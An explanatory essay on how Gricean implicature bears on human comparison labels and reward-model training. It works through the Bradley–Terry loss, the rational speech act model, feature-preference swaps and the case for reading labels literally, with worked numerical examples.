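# Gricean implicature in human preference labels and reward models

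## Implicature, comparison labels and where they meet

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers usually build one by showing people two answers to the same question, asking which is better, and fitting the scores to their choices. They then train the language model to give answers that score well. Implicature, a term from the philosophy of language, is what a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning of the words. Hearers work it out by assuming that the speaker is cooperative. People who compare answers rely on such assumptions when they read the question and the answers. They may also expect others to interpret their judgements this way, and whether a reward model should do so is an open question.

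In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture for a course on training from human feedback, Lambert compares two answers about the French capital, "Paris." and "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower." The annotator (a person, usually paid, who compares model answers and records a judgement) prefers the longer one.

Suppose an annotator is comparing two answers to the question "What is the capital of France?" Both correctly name Paris, so the annotator has to choose on some other ground. Preferring the longer answer means assuming that the person asking would welcome a date and a landmark, or that the developer wants fuller answers, while preferring the shorter one means assuming that someone who asks for a name wants only a name. A traveller might like the mention of the Eiffel Tower, but a programmer pasting the reply into a table would have to delete it. Either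 choice produces the same kind of record, a comparison label, which shows only which answer the annotator judged better.

### Grice's maxims and the marks of an implicature

The standard account of how people fill such gaps comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, observed that talk is normally a joint effort with some purpose that both sides accept, and that each participant expects the others to contribute what that purpose requires at that point. He named this the cooperative principle and placed four groups of maxims under it:

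- Quantity: be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more informative than that.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Grice worded the maxims as commands, but they function as expectations, both in conversation and outside it. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

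A quantity inference starts from how much someone said. In the stock example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, a speaker says "Some athletes smoke" and the hearer infers that not all do, since a cooperative speaker who knew that all athletes smoke would have said so. A relation inference starts from the assumption that what someone said or showed is relevant to the purpose at hand. In Grice's example, a driver says "I am out of petrol" and hears that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the garage were shut, so the driver infers that the other person thinks it may well be open and have petrol to sell.

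Grice was unsure about the second half of the quantity maxim, the rule against saying too much, and his reasons apply to the longer answer about Paris. He thought extra information might only waste time, but might also mislead hearers, who may assume it was included for a reason. He also suspected that the maxim of relation already excluded it. *Revising and extending Gricean maxims* (Schwellenbach, 2025) recounts how Grice later conceded that the maxims are less independent than his list suggests, and how later theorists reduced them to three, two or one principles without agreeing on which. Schwellenbach thinks better definitions can keep informativeness and relevance apart, and blames part of the confusion on Grice's phrase "as is required". The two are hard for annotators to separate in practice, because whether mentioning the Eiffel Tower is too much information depends on what the information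 is for.

One of the three marks of an implicature is that the hearer must be able to work it out by argument, even if they first grasped it by intuition. Grice's pattern for the argument is roughly this. The speaker said p. There is no reason to think that the speaker has stopped cooperating, and the speaker could not be cooperating without also believing q. The speaker knows that the hearer can see this, and has done nothing to stop the hearer from concluding q. So the speaker has implicated q.

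A speaker must also be able to cancel an implicature. "Some athletes smoke" suggests that not all do, but the speaker can add "indeed, all do" without contradiction, so "not all" is not part of the sentence's literal meaning. Adding "indeed, none do" would contradict the sentence. Context can also cancel the implicature. If the question was whether the speaker knows that all athletes smoke, "some athletes smoke" more naturally suggests that the speaker does not know.

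For preference labels, the most important feature of implicature is that it depends on what else the speaker could have said. Grice imagines a teacher who writes a reference for a philosophy job and mentions only the candidate's excellent English and regular attendance. The letter is damning because the teacher knows the pupil, knows that the reader wants more, and could have written more. But theorists have trouble saying which alternatives count. "Several athletes smoke" and "13% of all athletes smoke" are also more informative than "some athletes smoke", yet nobody takes a speaker who says "some" to be denying them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this "symmetry" problem as serious, since the same reasoning that yields the right inference also yields any number of wrong ones. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*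 (2026) used language models to generate the alternatives. Across its datasets, its computational models fitted human interpretations better with Gricean assumptions than with other assumptions or none. This supports Grice's account of what hearers assume, but leaves open whether an annotator's choice of label should be interpreted the same way.

The alternatives to a preference label are known, because they are the buttons on the screen. This removes much of the symmetry problem, but it also leaves very little to infer beyond the label's literal meaning. If the only buttons are "A is better" and "B is better", an annotator who presses the second has not passed over a stronger statement, and choosing B literally means rejecting A. A quantity inference requires more options, such as a button for ties, a scale for strength of preference or a box for comments.

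### Meaning something and being a sign of it

Even when annotators have many options, a choice carries an implicature only if the annotator means something by it. *Meaning* (Grice, 1957) distinguishes what a sign indicates from what a person means by it. Spots mean measles only if the patient actually has measles, and nobody means anything by them. When somebody rings the bell of a bus three times to mean that the bus is full, the rings mean this even if the conductor has miscounted.

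For Grice, to mean something by an act is, roughly, to intend it to produce an effect in an audience by means of the audience's recognition of that intention. To show why the intention alone is not enough, he compares showing Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X and showing him a drawing of the same scene. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he came across it by accident. The drawing would do so only if he took it as an attempt to inform him, and not as a doodle.

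A label can carry an implicature only if the annotator is pedagogic: they pick the label for what it will teach the learner, and they count on the learner to see this. Such an annotator means something by the label. An annotator who picks the answer they like only shows a preference, as a spontaneous frown shows displeasure, though the database entry looks the same in both cases.

Grice describes an examiner who fails a candidate, intending to distress the candidate and intending the candidate to recognise that intention. Grice would still not say that the examiner meant anything by the failing mark, because it would distress the candidate even if the intention went unnoticed. He contrasts this with snubbing an acquaintance in the street, which hurts only because the acquaintance sees that it is deliberate. In ordinary reward-model training, a comparison label works like the failing mark.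 It changes the scores of the two answers whatever the annotator hoped to convey, and no step in the procedure depends on recognising what that was.

A learner can still infer a lot from signs, as doctors infer illness from spots. But these inferences need evidence about which labels go with which preferences. They cannot rely on the presumption that a cooperative speaker chose the label to be informative. Grice's argument from "some" to "not all" depends on that presumption.

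### From comparisons to scores

Developers collect comparisons in several ways. In the early research interface for Anthropic's Claude models, as Lambert describes it, annotators reviewed a whole conversation and then rated the replies. OpenAI has shown ChatGPT users two completions side by side. The public leaderboard Chatbot Arena let voters declare a tie. Some interfaces also collect a strength label, which records how much better the preferred answer is. One common scale has five points with a tie in the middle. The early Claude scale had eight points and no tie, so annotators had to favor one answer. Almost everyone then reduces these comparisons to a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer before training.

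Outsiders seldom see the detailed instructions that companies agree with the vendors who supply their labels. OpenAI's 2022 instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were one of the first public examples. So for most datasets, an outsider cannot tell whether the annotators had guidance about length or had to guess. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cautions that preference data are judgements people make under instructions and time pressure, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree.

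The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out in the form that developers use. Each answer has a latent strength, and the choices that people make are a noisy reflection of those strengths. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of answers A and B, the chance that a judge prefers A is

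$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If a reward model scores two answers 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model gives the first answer a 73% chance of winning. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same figure, because only the difference counts. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that the constant added to both scores can vary between prompts, so a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts. A comparison can show only that one answer beat another, which doesn't establish that the answer is good.

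To get the scores, developers take a language model and add a small output layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and answer into a single number. They then adjust the whole to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, on average over the dataset, the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

If the annotator chose the answer with the score of 1.2, the loss is about 0.31, and training pushes the two scores further apart. If the annotator chose the other answer, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the scores towards each other and eventually past each other. The push is nearly three times as strong in the second case (0.73 against 0.27).

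The formula includes only the two scores and the winner. It omits the other buttons the annotator could have pressed, the instructions, and how the annotator understood the question. This is the literal reading of a label, in which it is only a noisy choice of the better answer. In a pragmatic reading, the annotator chose the label partly to inform the learner, so the learner can draw further conclusions from what the annotator did not choose or say.

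By 2026, human comparisons were one source of reward among several. Programs can check whether code runs or a sum is right. A rubric lists criteria, and a judge, often another language model, marks an answer against each one. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with pairwise comparison, which reduces all the criteria to one choice. Generative reward models, in the taxonomy of *RightDiff* (2026), write out a judgement before they state a preference. Some reward models need no annotators. Researchers have trained one by treating the real continuation of a web text as chosen and continuations of other texts as rejected.

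Developers still calibrate many of these tools against human comparisons. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) trains its rubric method on about 36,000 pairs of chosen and rejected responses from the HelpSteer3 dataset. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines an AI judge's task as predicting which of two outputs a human user would prefer, and tests judges on 6,858 user votes between pairs of websites.

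The fullest recent description is Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the company's open-weight model Beam. The company combines programmatic checks, rubrics and a generative reward model, and treats human judgement as the ultimate ground truth for conversational quality. Every two weeks it collected new labels on 200 to 300 prompts. Five annotators compared each pair of answers and rated the answers on nine attributes, and the company used the mean of the three who agreed most closely as the official label. Two of the attributes are close to the two halves of Grice's quantity maxim: "coverage" (whether the answer addresses all the relevant parts of the request in enough depth) and "focus" (whether it avoids tangents, filler and repetition). Coverage had the most weight in people's preferences between early, weak versions of the model, but its weight fell and the weight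 of focus rose as the versions got stronger. So the amount of information that annotators reward depends on the answers they have been seeing, and a reward model trained on one month's labels could have the wrong balance a few months later.

### Three places where implicature enters

Implicature can enter comparison labeling in the prompt and the answers, the task as the annotator reads it, and the label. Each has its own speaker and hearer.

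In the prompt and the answers, the speakers are the user and the language model, and the annotator interprets what they say. The annotator may consider what the user wanted beyond the literal question, or whether the date in the longer answer suggests that the date matters. Reflection AI includes this kind of interpretation in its attributes, since "intent understanding" covers the user's implicit needs. An annotator who marks an answer down for missing the point of a question has used a relation inference, but the label that records the verdict can be entirely literal. A model trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss can learn the pattern, given enough examples and an underlying language model able to represent it.

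In a preference-labeling task, the designer is the speaker and the annotator is the listener. An annotator who is asked "Which response is better?" about two correct answers that differ mainly in length may reason that the designer would not have asked unless the difference mattered. Survey researchers are familiar with a similar habit in respondents, who read meaning into the layout of a questionnaire. Any damage happens before training begins. The annotator may choose the longer answer because they think the designer wants it, and the reward model is then trained on that choice as evidence of what makes an answer good.

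The annotator is the speaker only in the label itself, where the learner is the audience. Suppose the screen had a button for ties and the annotator of the Paris pair did not press it. A learner that interprets labels pragmatically could infer that the annotator thought the extra detail worth rewarding and meant the label to communicate this. Grice stated his maxims for the exchange of information and remarked that they would need widening to cover talk that aims to direct what others do. A label meant to shape a model would fall under the wider version. Whether annotators mean their labels this way is a factual question, and their skill at reading implicature in answers does not settle it, because a person who understands implicature can still press a button only to record which reply they liked.

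There are four views on how developers should handle implicature in preference labels. The first is that the learner should treat labels as messages and reason about why the annotator chose this label over the others. The rational speech act model, a probabilistic model of a listener who reasons about a speaker, does this for sentences, and *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) did it for teachers' remarks by building in simple assumptions about quantity and relation. The second is that the learner should read labels literally, because a wrong theory of the speaker can be worse than none. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), a pragmatic listener who overestimated how far ahead the speaker was looking did worse than a literal one. The third is that the reward model should learn what prompts and answers imply but take the label at face value. This fits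 the older practice, documented by Krause and Vossen (2024) in *The Gricean Maxims in NLP*, of using the maxims to guide human evaluation of generated text. The fourth is that developers should redesign the labelling task so that annotators state the purposes, reasons and degrees of preference that a learner would otherwise have to guess.

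## The case for reading labels as messages

The first of the four views treats the annotator as a teacher. A teacher who wants a learner to do well says what matters and leaves out what does not, so a learner who can count on this may also draw conclusions from what the teacher omits. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) claim that a person who explains that colour and shape decided their choice between two mushrooms has also revealed that weight did not.

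People who hold this view accept that a label records a choice, but they object to collecting only choices. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares learning from preferences to offering an expert forager pairs of mushrooms and noting which one the expert eats. Few beginners would learn that way if the expert were willing to talk.

### The rational speech act model

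The rational speech act model turns Grice's reasoning into arithmetic. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains it with a small game. A speaker sees a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and must identify one of them to a listener with a single word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

The model starts with a literal listener, $L_0$, who knows only what the words mean:

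$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto T(u,s)\,P(s).$$

Here $s$ is an object, $u$ is a word, $T(u,s)$ is 1 if the word is true of the object and 0 otherwise, and $P(s)$ is the object's prior probability. When this listener hears "blue", it assigns probability 1/2 to the blue square and 1/2 to the blue circle.

The speaker, $S_1$, chooses words for their effect on that listener:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_{L_0}(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big).$$

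$C(u)$ is the effort of saying the word, and $\alpha$ sets how reliably the speaker picks the best one. With $\alpha = 1$ and equal effort for every word, a speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third of the time, because "circle" identifies the object while "blue" fits two objects. No single word identifies the blue square, so a speaker who means it says "blue" or "square" equally often.

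The pragmatic listener, $L_1$, reasons backwards from the speaker's habits:

$$P_{L_1}(s \mid u) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid s)\,P(s).$$

On hearing "blue", this listener weighs one half for the square against one third for the circle, and so assigns 60% probability to the blue square and 40% to the blue circle. With $\alpha = 4$, the probability of the square rises to 89%. "Blue" is equally true of both objects, so the listener favors the square only because the speaker could have said "circle" but didn't. The same calculation gives a listener who hears "some athletes smoke" a 75% belief that not all do.

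These inferences are matters of degree, and other evidence can outweigh them. If the listener initially thought the circle was more than one and a half times as likely as the square, then with $\alpha = 1$ they would still think the circle more likely after hearing "blue". Under a rule such as "whatever the speaker leaves out is irrelevant", the inference would be the same regardless of other evidence.

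Scontras and colleagues also show how the speaker's formula splits into factors for truth, informativeness and economy, which correspond to Grice's maxims of quality, quantity and manner. The maxim of relation has no factor of its own, but later versions of the model include it by adding a question that the conversation is meant to answer. In the model by Sumers and colleagues, the speaker instead tries to increase the listener's future rewards, so a true remark that would not change what the listener does has no value.

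### A human who teaches and a robot that expects it

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, apply the same structure to actions. A human and a robot work towards a shared goal $\theta$ that only the human knows. The human chooses an action $a_H$ with probability

$$\pi_H(a_H \mid s, b, a_R; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; \theta)\big),$$

where $s$ is now the state of the task, $a_R$ is the robot's action, $b$ is the robot's current belief about the goal, and $Q$ is how well the pair can expect to do from that point on. The robot then updates its belief by

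$$b'(\theta) \propto \pi_H(a_H \mid s, b, a_R; \theta)\, b(\theta).$$

These are the speaker and the pragmatic listener again, with $\beta$ in place of $\alpha$. The human counts as a teacher because $b$ appears inside $Q$, so the value of an action includes whatever the robot will learn from it. This holds even if the human only wants dinner and doesn't care about teaching for its own sake.

In the test case, a human making dinner wants soup, which has no spinach, but the robot starts out believing that the human wants salad, which does. At one point the human waits. A robot that assumes the human acts as if the robot already knew the recipe reaches the wrong conclusion and keeps it. A robot that expects the human to teach concludes that the recipe is soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach.

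With four possible recipes and a fairly reliable simulated human ($\beta = 5$), a pair in which the human taught and the robot interpreted cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a pair in which the human ignored what the robot might infer. With an erratic human ($\beta = 1$), the two pairs succeeded 29% and 24% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore depends on the human choosing reliably. The robot also had the correct model of the human in these simulations.

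Fisac and colleagues point out the further difficulty that more than one convention can work. If both sides take pressing a blue button to mean "fetch the red object", the arrangement is odd but consistent. An annotator and a developer who have never met face the same problem when the annotator leaves something unmentioned. An annotator who does not mention length may mean that length did not matter, or that both answers were about the right length.

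### What two buttons leave out

Neither model gets much out of a bare choice between A and B. Let $z$ be the difference between the two answers' scores. Suppose the literal listener uses the Bradley–Terry model, and beforehand thinks each answer equally likely to win. A speaker who picks the label in order to inform this listener, with both buttons equally easy to press, chooses A with probability

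$$P_{S_1}(A \mid z) = \frac{\sigma(z)^{\alpha}}{\sigma(z)^{\alpha} + \sigma(-z)^{\alpha}} = \sigma(\alpha z).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a steeper slope, or exactly the Bradley–Terry model when $\alpha = 1$. A larger $\alpha$ means treating the label as more reliable, but it doesn't help determine whether the annotator chose A for its accuracy, length or tone.

Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, limit how much information such labels can provide. A learner that picks its own pairs gains at most one bit per answer on average, enough to rule out half of the possibilities it is still considering. A teacher who knows the goal and picks the pair can help the learner rule out more, and in the paper's simulations a perfectly informed teacher needed about half as many rounds. But annotators of model answers seldom pick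 the pairs, so defenders of the pragmatic reading have mostly studied people who can say something as well as choose.

### Learning from remarks

The simplest version of the idea is in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, where two people played a game as learner and teacher. The learner steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points, but only the teacher could see the values. After each round, the teacher typed whatever comments they liked. The 104 pairs of people produced 1,040 messages, which the researchers used to design and test artificial learners.

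Their literal learner gives each remark a sentiment score between −30 and +30, works out which features the remark is about, and adjusts its estimates to fit. "I think Yellow is bad" scores −16 and lowers the estimate for yellow. The pragmatic learner adds two rules, one for quantity and one for relation. The quantity rule covers neutral remarks like "pink circles", which teachers often typed without further comment. A teacher who mentions pink circles usually means that they are good, so the learner scores the remark +15. The relation rule assumes that teachers mention the features that matter, so after every update the learner makes a second one with a score of −30 for all the features the remark left out.

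The researchers then paired 148 new people with their artificial learners for ten rounds each. The literal learner earned 34.7% of the highest possible score and the pragmatic learner 42.8%. The estimated gap between them was 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). A neural network trained on the human games earned 35.0%. Human learners in the original games had earned 44.3%, with some help from seeing their running scores, which the programs did not use.

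This is good evidence that people's remarks carry more than their literal content and that even a crude rule can recover some of it. But the rules do not come from the recursion. The researchers chose −30 by trying different values and keeping the one that worked best. This value also counts against any feature the speaker doesn't mention, which is a stronger assumption than that the feature does not matter. That may be reasonable in a game where a teacher who praises pink squares is usually passing over worse objects. Applied to written answers, it would treat an annotator's praise for accuracy as criticism of the answer's politeness.

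Sumers and colleagues later derived the inference from a model of the speaker. In their experiment 99 people advised tourists on which mushrooms to pick, 28 tourists each. For every tourist they chose an instruction (take this mushroom) or a description (spots are worth +1) from a menu. Some tourists would visit only the patch on the screen, and others would go on to patches that the adviser could not see. The model has a setting for this, the horizon $H$, which is the number of choices the listener will make:

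$$U = \tfrac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \big(1 - \tfrac{1}{H}\big)\,U_{\text{future}}.$$

Much as the formula predicts, people mostly gave instructions when $H$ was 1 and descriptions when it was larger. A literal listener who acted on their advice earned an average reward of 0.79 in future patches. A pragmatic listener who had to infer the horizon as well as the values earned 0.94, slightly more than one who knew the horizon (0.93). Two listeners with a fixed guess at the horizon earned 0.83 and 0.91. So in this experiment listeners earned more with even a partly wrong theory of the speaker than with none, although there is also a proof that literal reading is more robust than pragmatic reading.

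Most of the gain came from instructions. When people described a feature outright, the pragmatic listener could add less. In theory, a speaker who cares only about the listener's rewards should exaggerate, for instance by calling a +1 feature a +2, but participants regularly chose the true value.

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) studies free text about flights. A customer who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when they could have identified it as the expensive one probably cares about the airline. The paper's model assumes that customers speak partly to get the right flight now and partly to describe their tastes. Given new sets of three flights, it picked the customer's best one 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% for a model that used only the flight the customer asked for and 57.8% for one that used only the description of their tastes. Two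 versions that did not reason about the customer's choice of words scored 53.6% and 52.7%.

The researchers tested on the 91 of 813 games in which the two players understood each other best. They also noticed that customers tend to mention the features they feel most strongly about. If so, a customer who doesn't mention price may still care about it, but less than about the features they did mention.

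### Feature preferences

Peng and colleagues applied the idea to comparison labels. They assume an item's value is a weighted sum of the values of its features, and they ask the annotator for two things in addition to the usual choice.

One is a set of feature-level comparisons. After saying which of two mushrooms is better, the annotator says whose size is better, whose colour is better, and so on. The learner fits all of these answers at once, using the loss

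$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{items}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{features}}.$$

The first part is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the two items. The second applies the same formula to each feature separately, comparing, say, the score for green with the score for brown. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 consistently worked best among the values tried.

The other addition is a description, in the annotator's own words, of which features mattered to the choice. Here the learner makes the pragmatic inference that any feature the annotator does not mention was irrelevant to that choice, and it uses this inference to create new training data. If weight is irrelevant, the annotator should still prefer the same mushroom after the two swap weights, so the learner adds the altered pair to the data with the same label. It does this for every combination of unmentioned features. Peng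 and colleagues considered asking annotators directly which features were irrelevant, but decided that the question would be redundant and the list possibly very long.

They first tested the method on simulated annotators who made no mistakes. Mushrooms had six features with three possible values each, and the reward functions depended on all six features, three of them, or only one. The full method needed fewer comparisons to find accurate rewards than a method that used choices alone, and it also beat versions that used only the feature questions or only the swaps. Its lead was largest when few features counted, as expected, because a perfect annotator who cares about all six features leaves nothing unmentioned to swap. The simulation is limited as evidence because these annotators named exactly the features that counted, which guaranteed that any feature they left out didn't matter.

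The second test used the flight data collected by Lin and colleagues. Peng and colleagues took 20 of the reward functions and the descriptions people had written for them, and had GPT-4 turn each description into a list of relevant features. The descriptions were messy (one was "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops"), but the full method still learned faster than the ordinary one.

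The third was a study of 36 people in three groups of 12. The first group only chose between mushrooms, the second also answered the feature questions, and the third did both and wrote descriptions. Each person answered 30 queries, five for each of six reward functions. The rewards learned from the third group's answers were again the most accurate, especially when few features mattered.

Peng and colleagues also measured how much effort each task took. People who answered feature questions found it harder to describe their preferences than those who only chose ($p = 0.02$), were more frustrated ($p = 0.01$) and took longer ($p = 0.03$). People who also wrote descriptions did not differ significantly from the choice-only group in difficulty ($p = 0.43$), frustration ($p = 0.19$) or time ($p = 0.41$). The researchers conclude that describing what matters comes more naturally than reporting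 on every feature. But the people who wrote descriptions had to answer the feature questions too, so it is odd that they found the work easier. With 12 people in a group, a few patient people could produce this pattern, and a real increase in effort could easily go undetected.

A more serious limit is that the participants worked from a reward function the researchers gave them, not from their own preferences. It listed what each feature was worth, and the researchers trained them to calculate a mushroom's tastiness from it. The participants could see which features counted for nothing, so they had an obvious reason to leave those out of a description. An annotator comparing two answers about tax law has no such list, and may not know whether length affected their choice, or how much. The study shows that people can communicate priorities they have been given. The learner also assumed that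 rewards were a weighted sum, which was correct because the researchers had built them that way.

### The swap in numbers

A small example shows what the swaps do and how they can go wrong. Suppose a reward model scores answers by a weighted sum of three features, accuracy, length and tone, and all the weights start at zero. An annotator prefers an answer that is one unit higher on accuracy, two units longer and one unit worse in tone than the alternative, a difference of $(1, 2, -1)$. Asked why, the annotator mentions only accuracy.

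The ordinary Bradley–Terry step, with a step size of 1, is the difference multiplied by how far the model's prediction fell short of certainty. With zero weights the model gave the preferred answer a 50% chance, so the step is

$$0.5 \times (1, 2, -1) = (0.5,\ 1,\ -0.5).$$

Length gains the most weight because the answers differed most in length, even though the annotator never mentioned it. The model now also rewards a worse tone. When two new answers have the same tone but one is one unit more accurate and two units shorter, the model predicts only an 18% chance that the more accurate answer wins.

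The pragmatic learner treats length and tone as irrelevant and makes every swap of the two. That gives four pairs, all with the same label:

| Swapped | Accuracy | Length | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| Length | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Tone | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Both | +1 | −2 | +1 |

The differences in length and tone cancel, so the average step is $0.5 \times (1, 0, 0)$. The model now gives the accurate but shorter answer in the new pair a 62% chance of being preferred. It has learned to ignore length and tone from a single comparison and one word of explanation. A literal learner would have needed many varied comparisons to rule them out.

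Suppose the annotator also cared about length, and mentioned only accuracy because it seemed the main thing. Say their true weights are 1 for accuracy, 1 for length and 0 for tone. In the second and fourth rows, the answer labeled as preferred is one unit better on accuracy but two units shorter, so to this annotator it is worth one unit less than the other answer. The annotator never saw these pairs, which are half of the training pairs, and would probably reject their labels. If tone has no weight, this happens whenever a unit of length is worth more than half a unit of accuracy.

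More data does not correct the mistake. If the annotator never mentions length, every pair enters the training set with the length difference in both directions, so the best-fitting weight for length is zero however many comparisons there are. A literal learner that saw enough varied pairs would eventually find the true weight.

Annotators can also leave out a feature because they never noticed it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the fact that people have limited attention, so they teach some features better than others.

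### Irrelevant here and irrelevant in general

An annotator who does not mention length may think that it made no difference between these two answers, or that it never makes a difference. Peng and colleagues distinguish the two readings and use the first, weaker one in their method, exchanging only the values that the two items actually have. Under the stronger reading, an unmentioned feature could take any possible value, so a mushroom feature with three values would give nine combinations instead of two. For the two answers about Paris, the weaker reading lets the learner conclude that one word or ten made no difference, and the stronger one would extend that conclusion to an answer of two thousand words.

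Restricting the swaps does not fully stop the inference from spreading to other questions. A weighted sum has only one weight for length, and every comparison adjusts it. Suppose the model's weight for length is 1, learned from other annotators on questions that call for detail, and its other weights are zero. When the model is then trained on the four pairs in the table, the average step lowers the weight for length by 0.76. The inference was that length is irrelevant here, but the model now gives length less weight on every question, because it cannot make the value of length depend on the question. A reward model built on a large language model can in principle do this.

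Work on robots suggests that when an instruction doesn't mention something, a learner should treat the silence as evidence of irrelevance that other data can overrule. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a person demonstrates a task and gives an instruction such as "stay away from the laptop", and a language model lists which parts of the scene are relevant to it. One version of the learner deletes everything else. Another keeps everything but is penalised whenever changing a supposedly irrelevant part changes the reward. When the lists were correct, both did better than a learner that simply took the instruction as an extra input. When the language model supplied the lists and made some mistakes, the version that deleted information performed poorly, but the penalised version still did well. The simple learner needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to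 match the penalised one.

Omissions are the mistakes that matter most. The language model kept every relevant part of the scene when the instructions were clear, but left out about 9% of the relevant parts when they were vague, such as "stay away". An annotator's one-line reason for preferring an answer is often closer to the vague instructions.

### Swapping the features of a text

Mushrooms and flights are described by lists of features, and a program can swap two entries in a list. Peng and colleagues doubt that swapping features will be easy with text, and give toxicity as an example of one that is hard to swap between two outputs. Length is also hard to swap, because swapping only the lengths of the two Paris answers would require a one-word answer that includes a date and a landmark, and a ten-word answer that only names the city. Peng and colleagues also concede that some preferences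 do not break down into features at all. For example, a person may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) offers a partial solution by having a language model write altered answers that differ mainly in one chosen attribute. To train the reward model to ignore irrelevant attributes, it takes two answers to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie. A model that rewards bullet points would then learn that they shouldn't raise the score of an answer that doesn't address the question. The tie is correct whatever the annotator had in mind, so this method doesn't require inferring anything from what the annotator left unsaid, but it also can't reveal what a particular annotator considered unimportant.

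Annotators' reasons can be useful without any swapping. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train reward models to list their reasons before giving a verdict, and reward them only if the verdict is right and the reasons match those that human annotators wrote. Their data come from HelpSteer3, which covers general conversation, code, science and several languages. The models recovered 37% of the human reasons, compared with 25% for models trained on verdicts alone, and their accuracy on two benchmarks was an average of 5% higher.

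Their scoring rule includes a mild form of the quantity inference. If the annotator gave accuracy as the only reason, a model that lists accuracy first and length second gets full marks, and a model that lists length first gets half. The model loses marks for putting an unmentioned reason ahead of a mentioned one, but not for adding one lower down. The rule therefore treats silence about length as a sign that length mattered less to the annotator than accuracy did, which fits what Lin and colleagues saw their customers do.

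## The case for reading labels literally

Drawing conclusions from what people leave out works only if they left it out for the reason the learner assumes. In the experiments with mushrooms and flights, the researchers could check this because they had set the goals themselves. A developer with a file of labels cannot check, and seldom knows whether the annotators were trying to teach anything. Any assumption about this will sometimes be wrong, so defenders of literal reading argue that the learner should use the one that does less harm when it is wrong. They hold that reading too much into a choice usually does more harm than reading too little.

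### Noisy choices from a set of options

A literal learner still pays attention to the options that people passed over. It assumes only that they passed them over because they liked them less. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula of this sort covers most of the ways in which people give feedback to robots:

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}.$$

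Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of options the person chose from, $c$ is the one they picked, $r$ is the reward they care about, and $\beta$ is how reliably they pick the best option. The grounding function $\psi$ translates each option into something the robot could do, so that the option has a reward.

In a comparison, the options are the two items on the screen, and they need no translation. The formula then becomes the Bradley–Terry model, with the score difference multiplied by $\beta$. When a person demonstrates a task, the options are all the paths they could have shown. When a person corrects a robot by pushing its arm, the options are all the pushes they could have given. The grounding turns a push into the robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new point. Even switching a robot off counts as a choice between letting it carry on and stopping it where it is.

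The learner knows the options for certain only in comparisons. In other cases it has to guess them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make its inferences worse. They also show that the same formula, applied to spoken instructions, is equivalent to the rational speech act model. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by standing still, but it can infer that a person who wanted that would have said so. An instruction is useful only for what the listener does with it, so choosing a good one involves thinking about the listener, whereas an annotator can press "A is better" because A is better, without thinking about any listener.

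*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses the formula to model demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) says that language model developers mostly assume, without noticing, that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. The literal reading is therefore the default, but few people who use it have argued for it.

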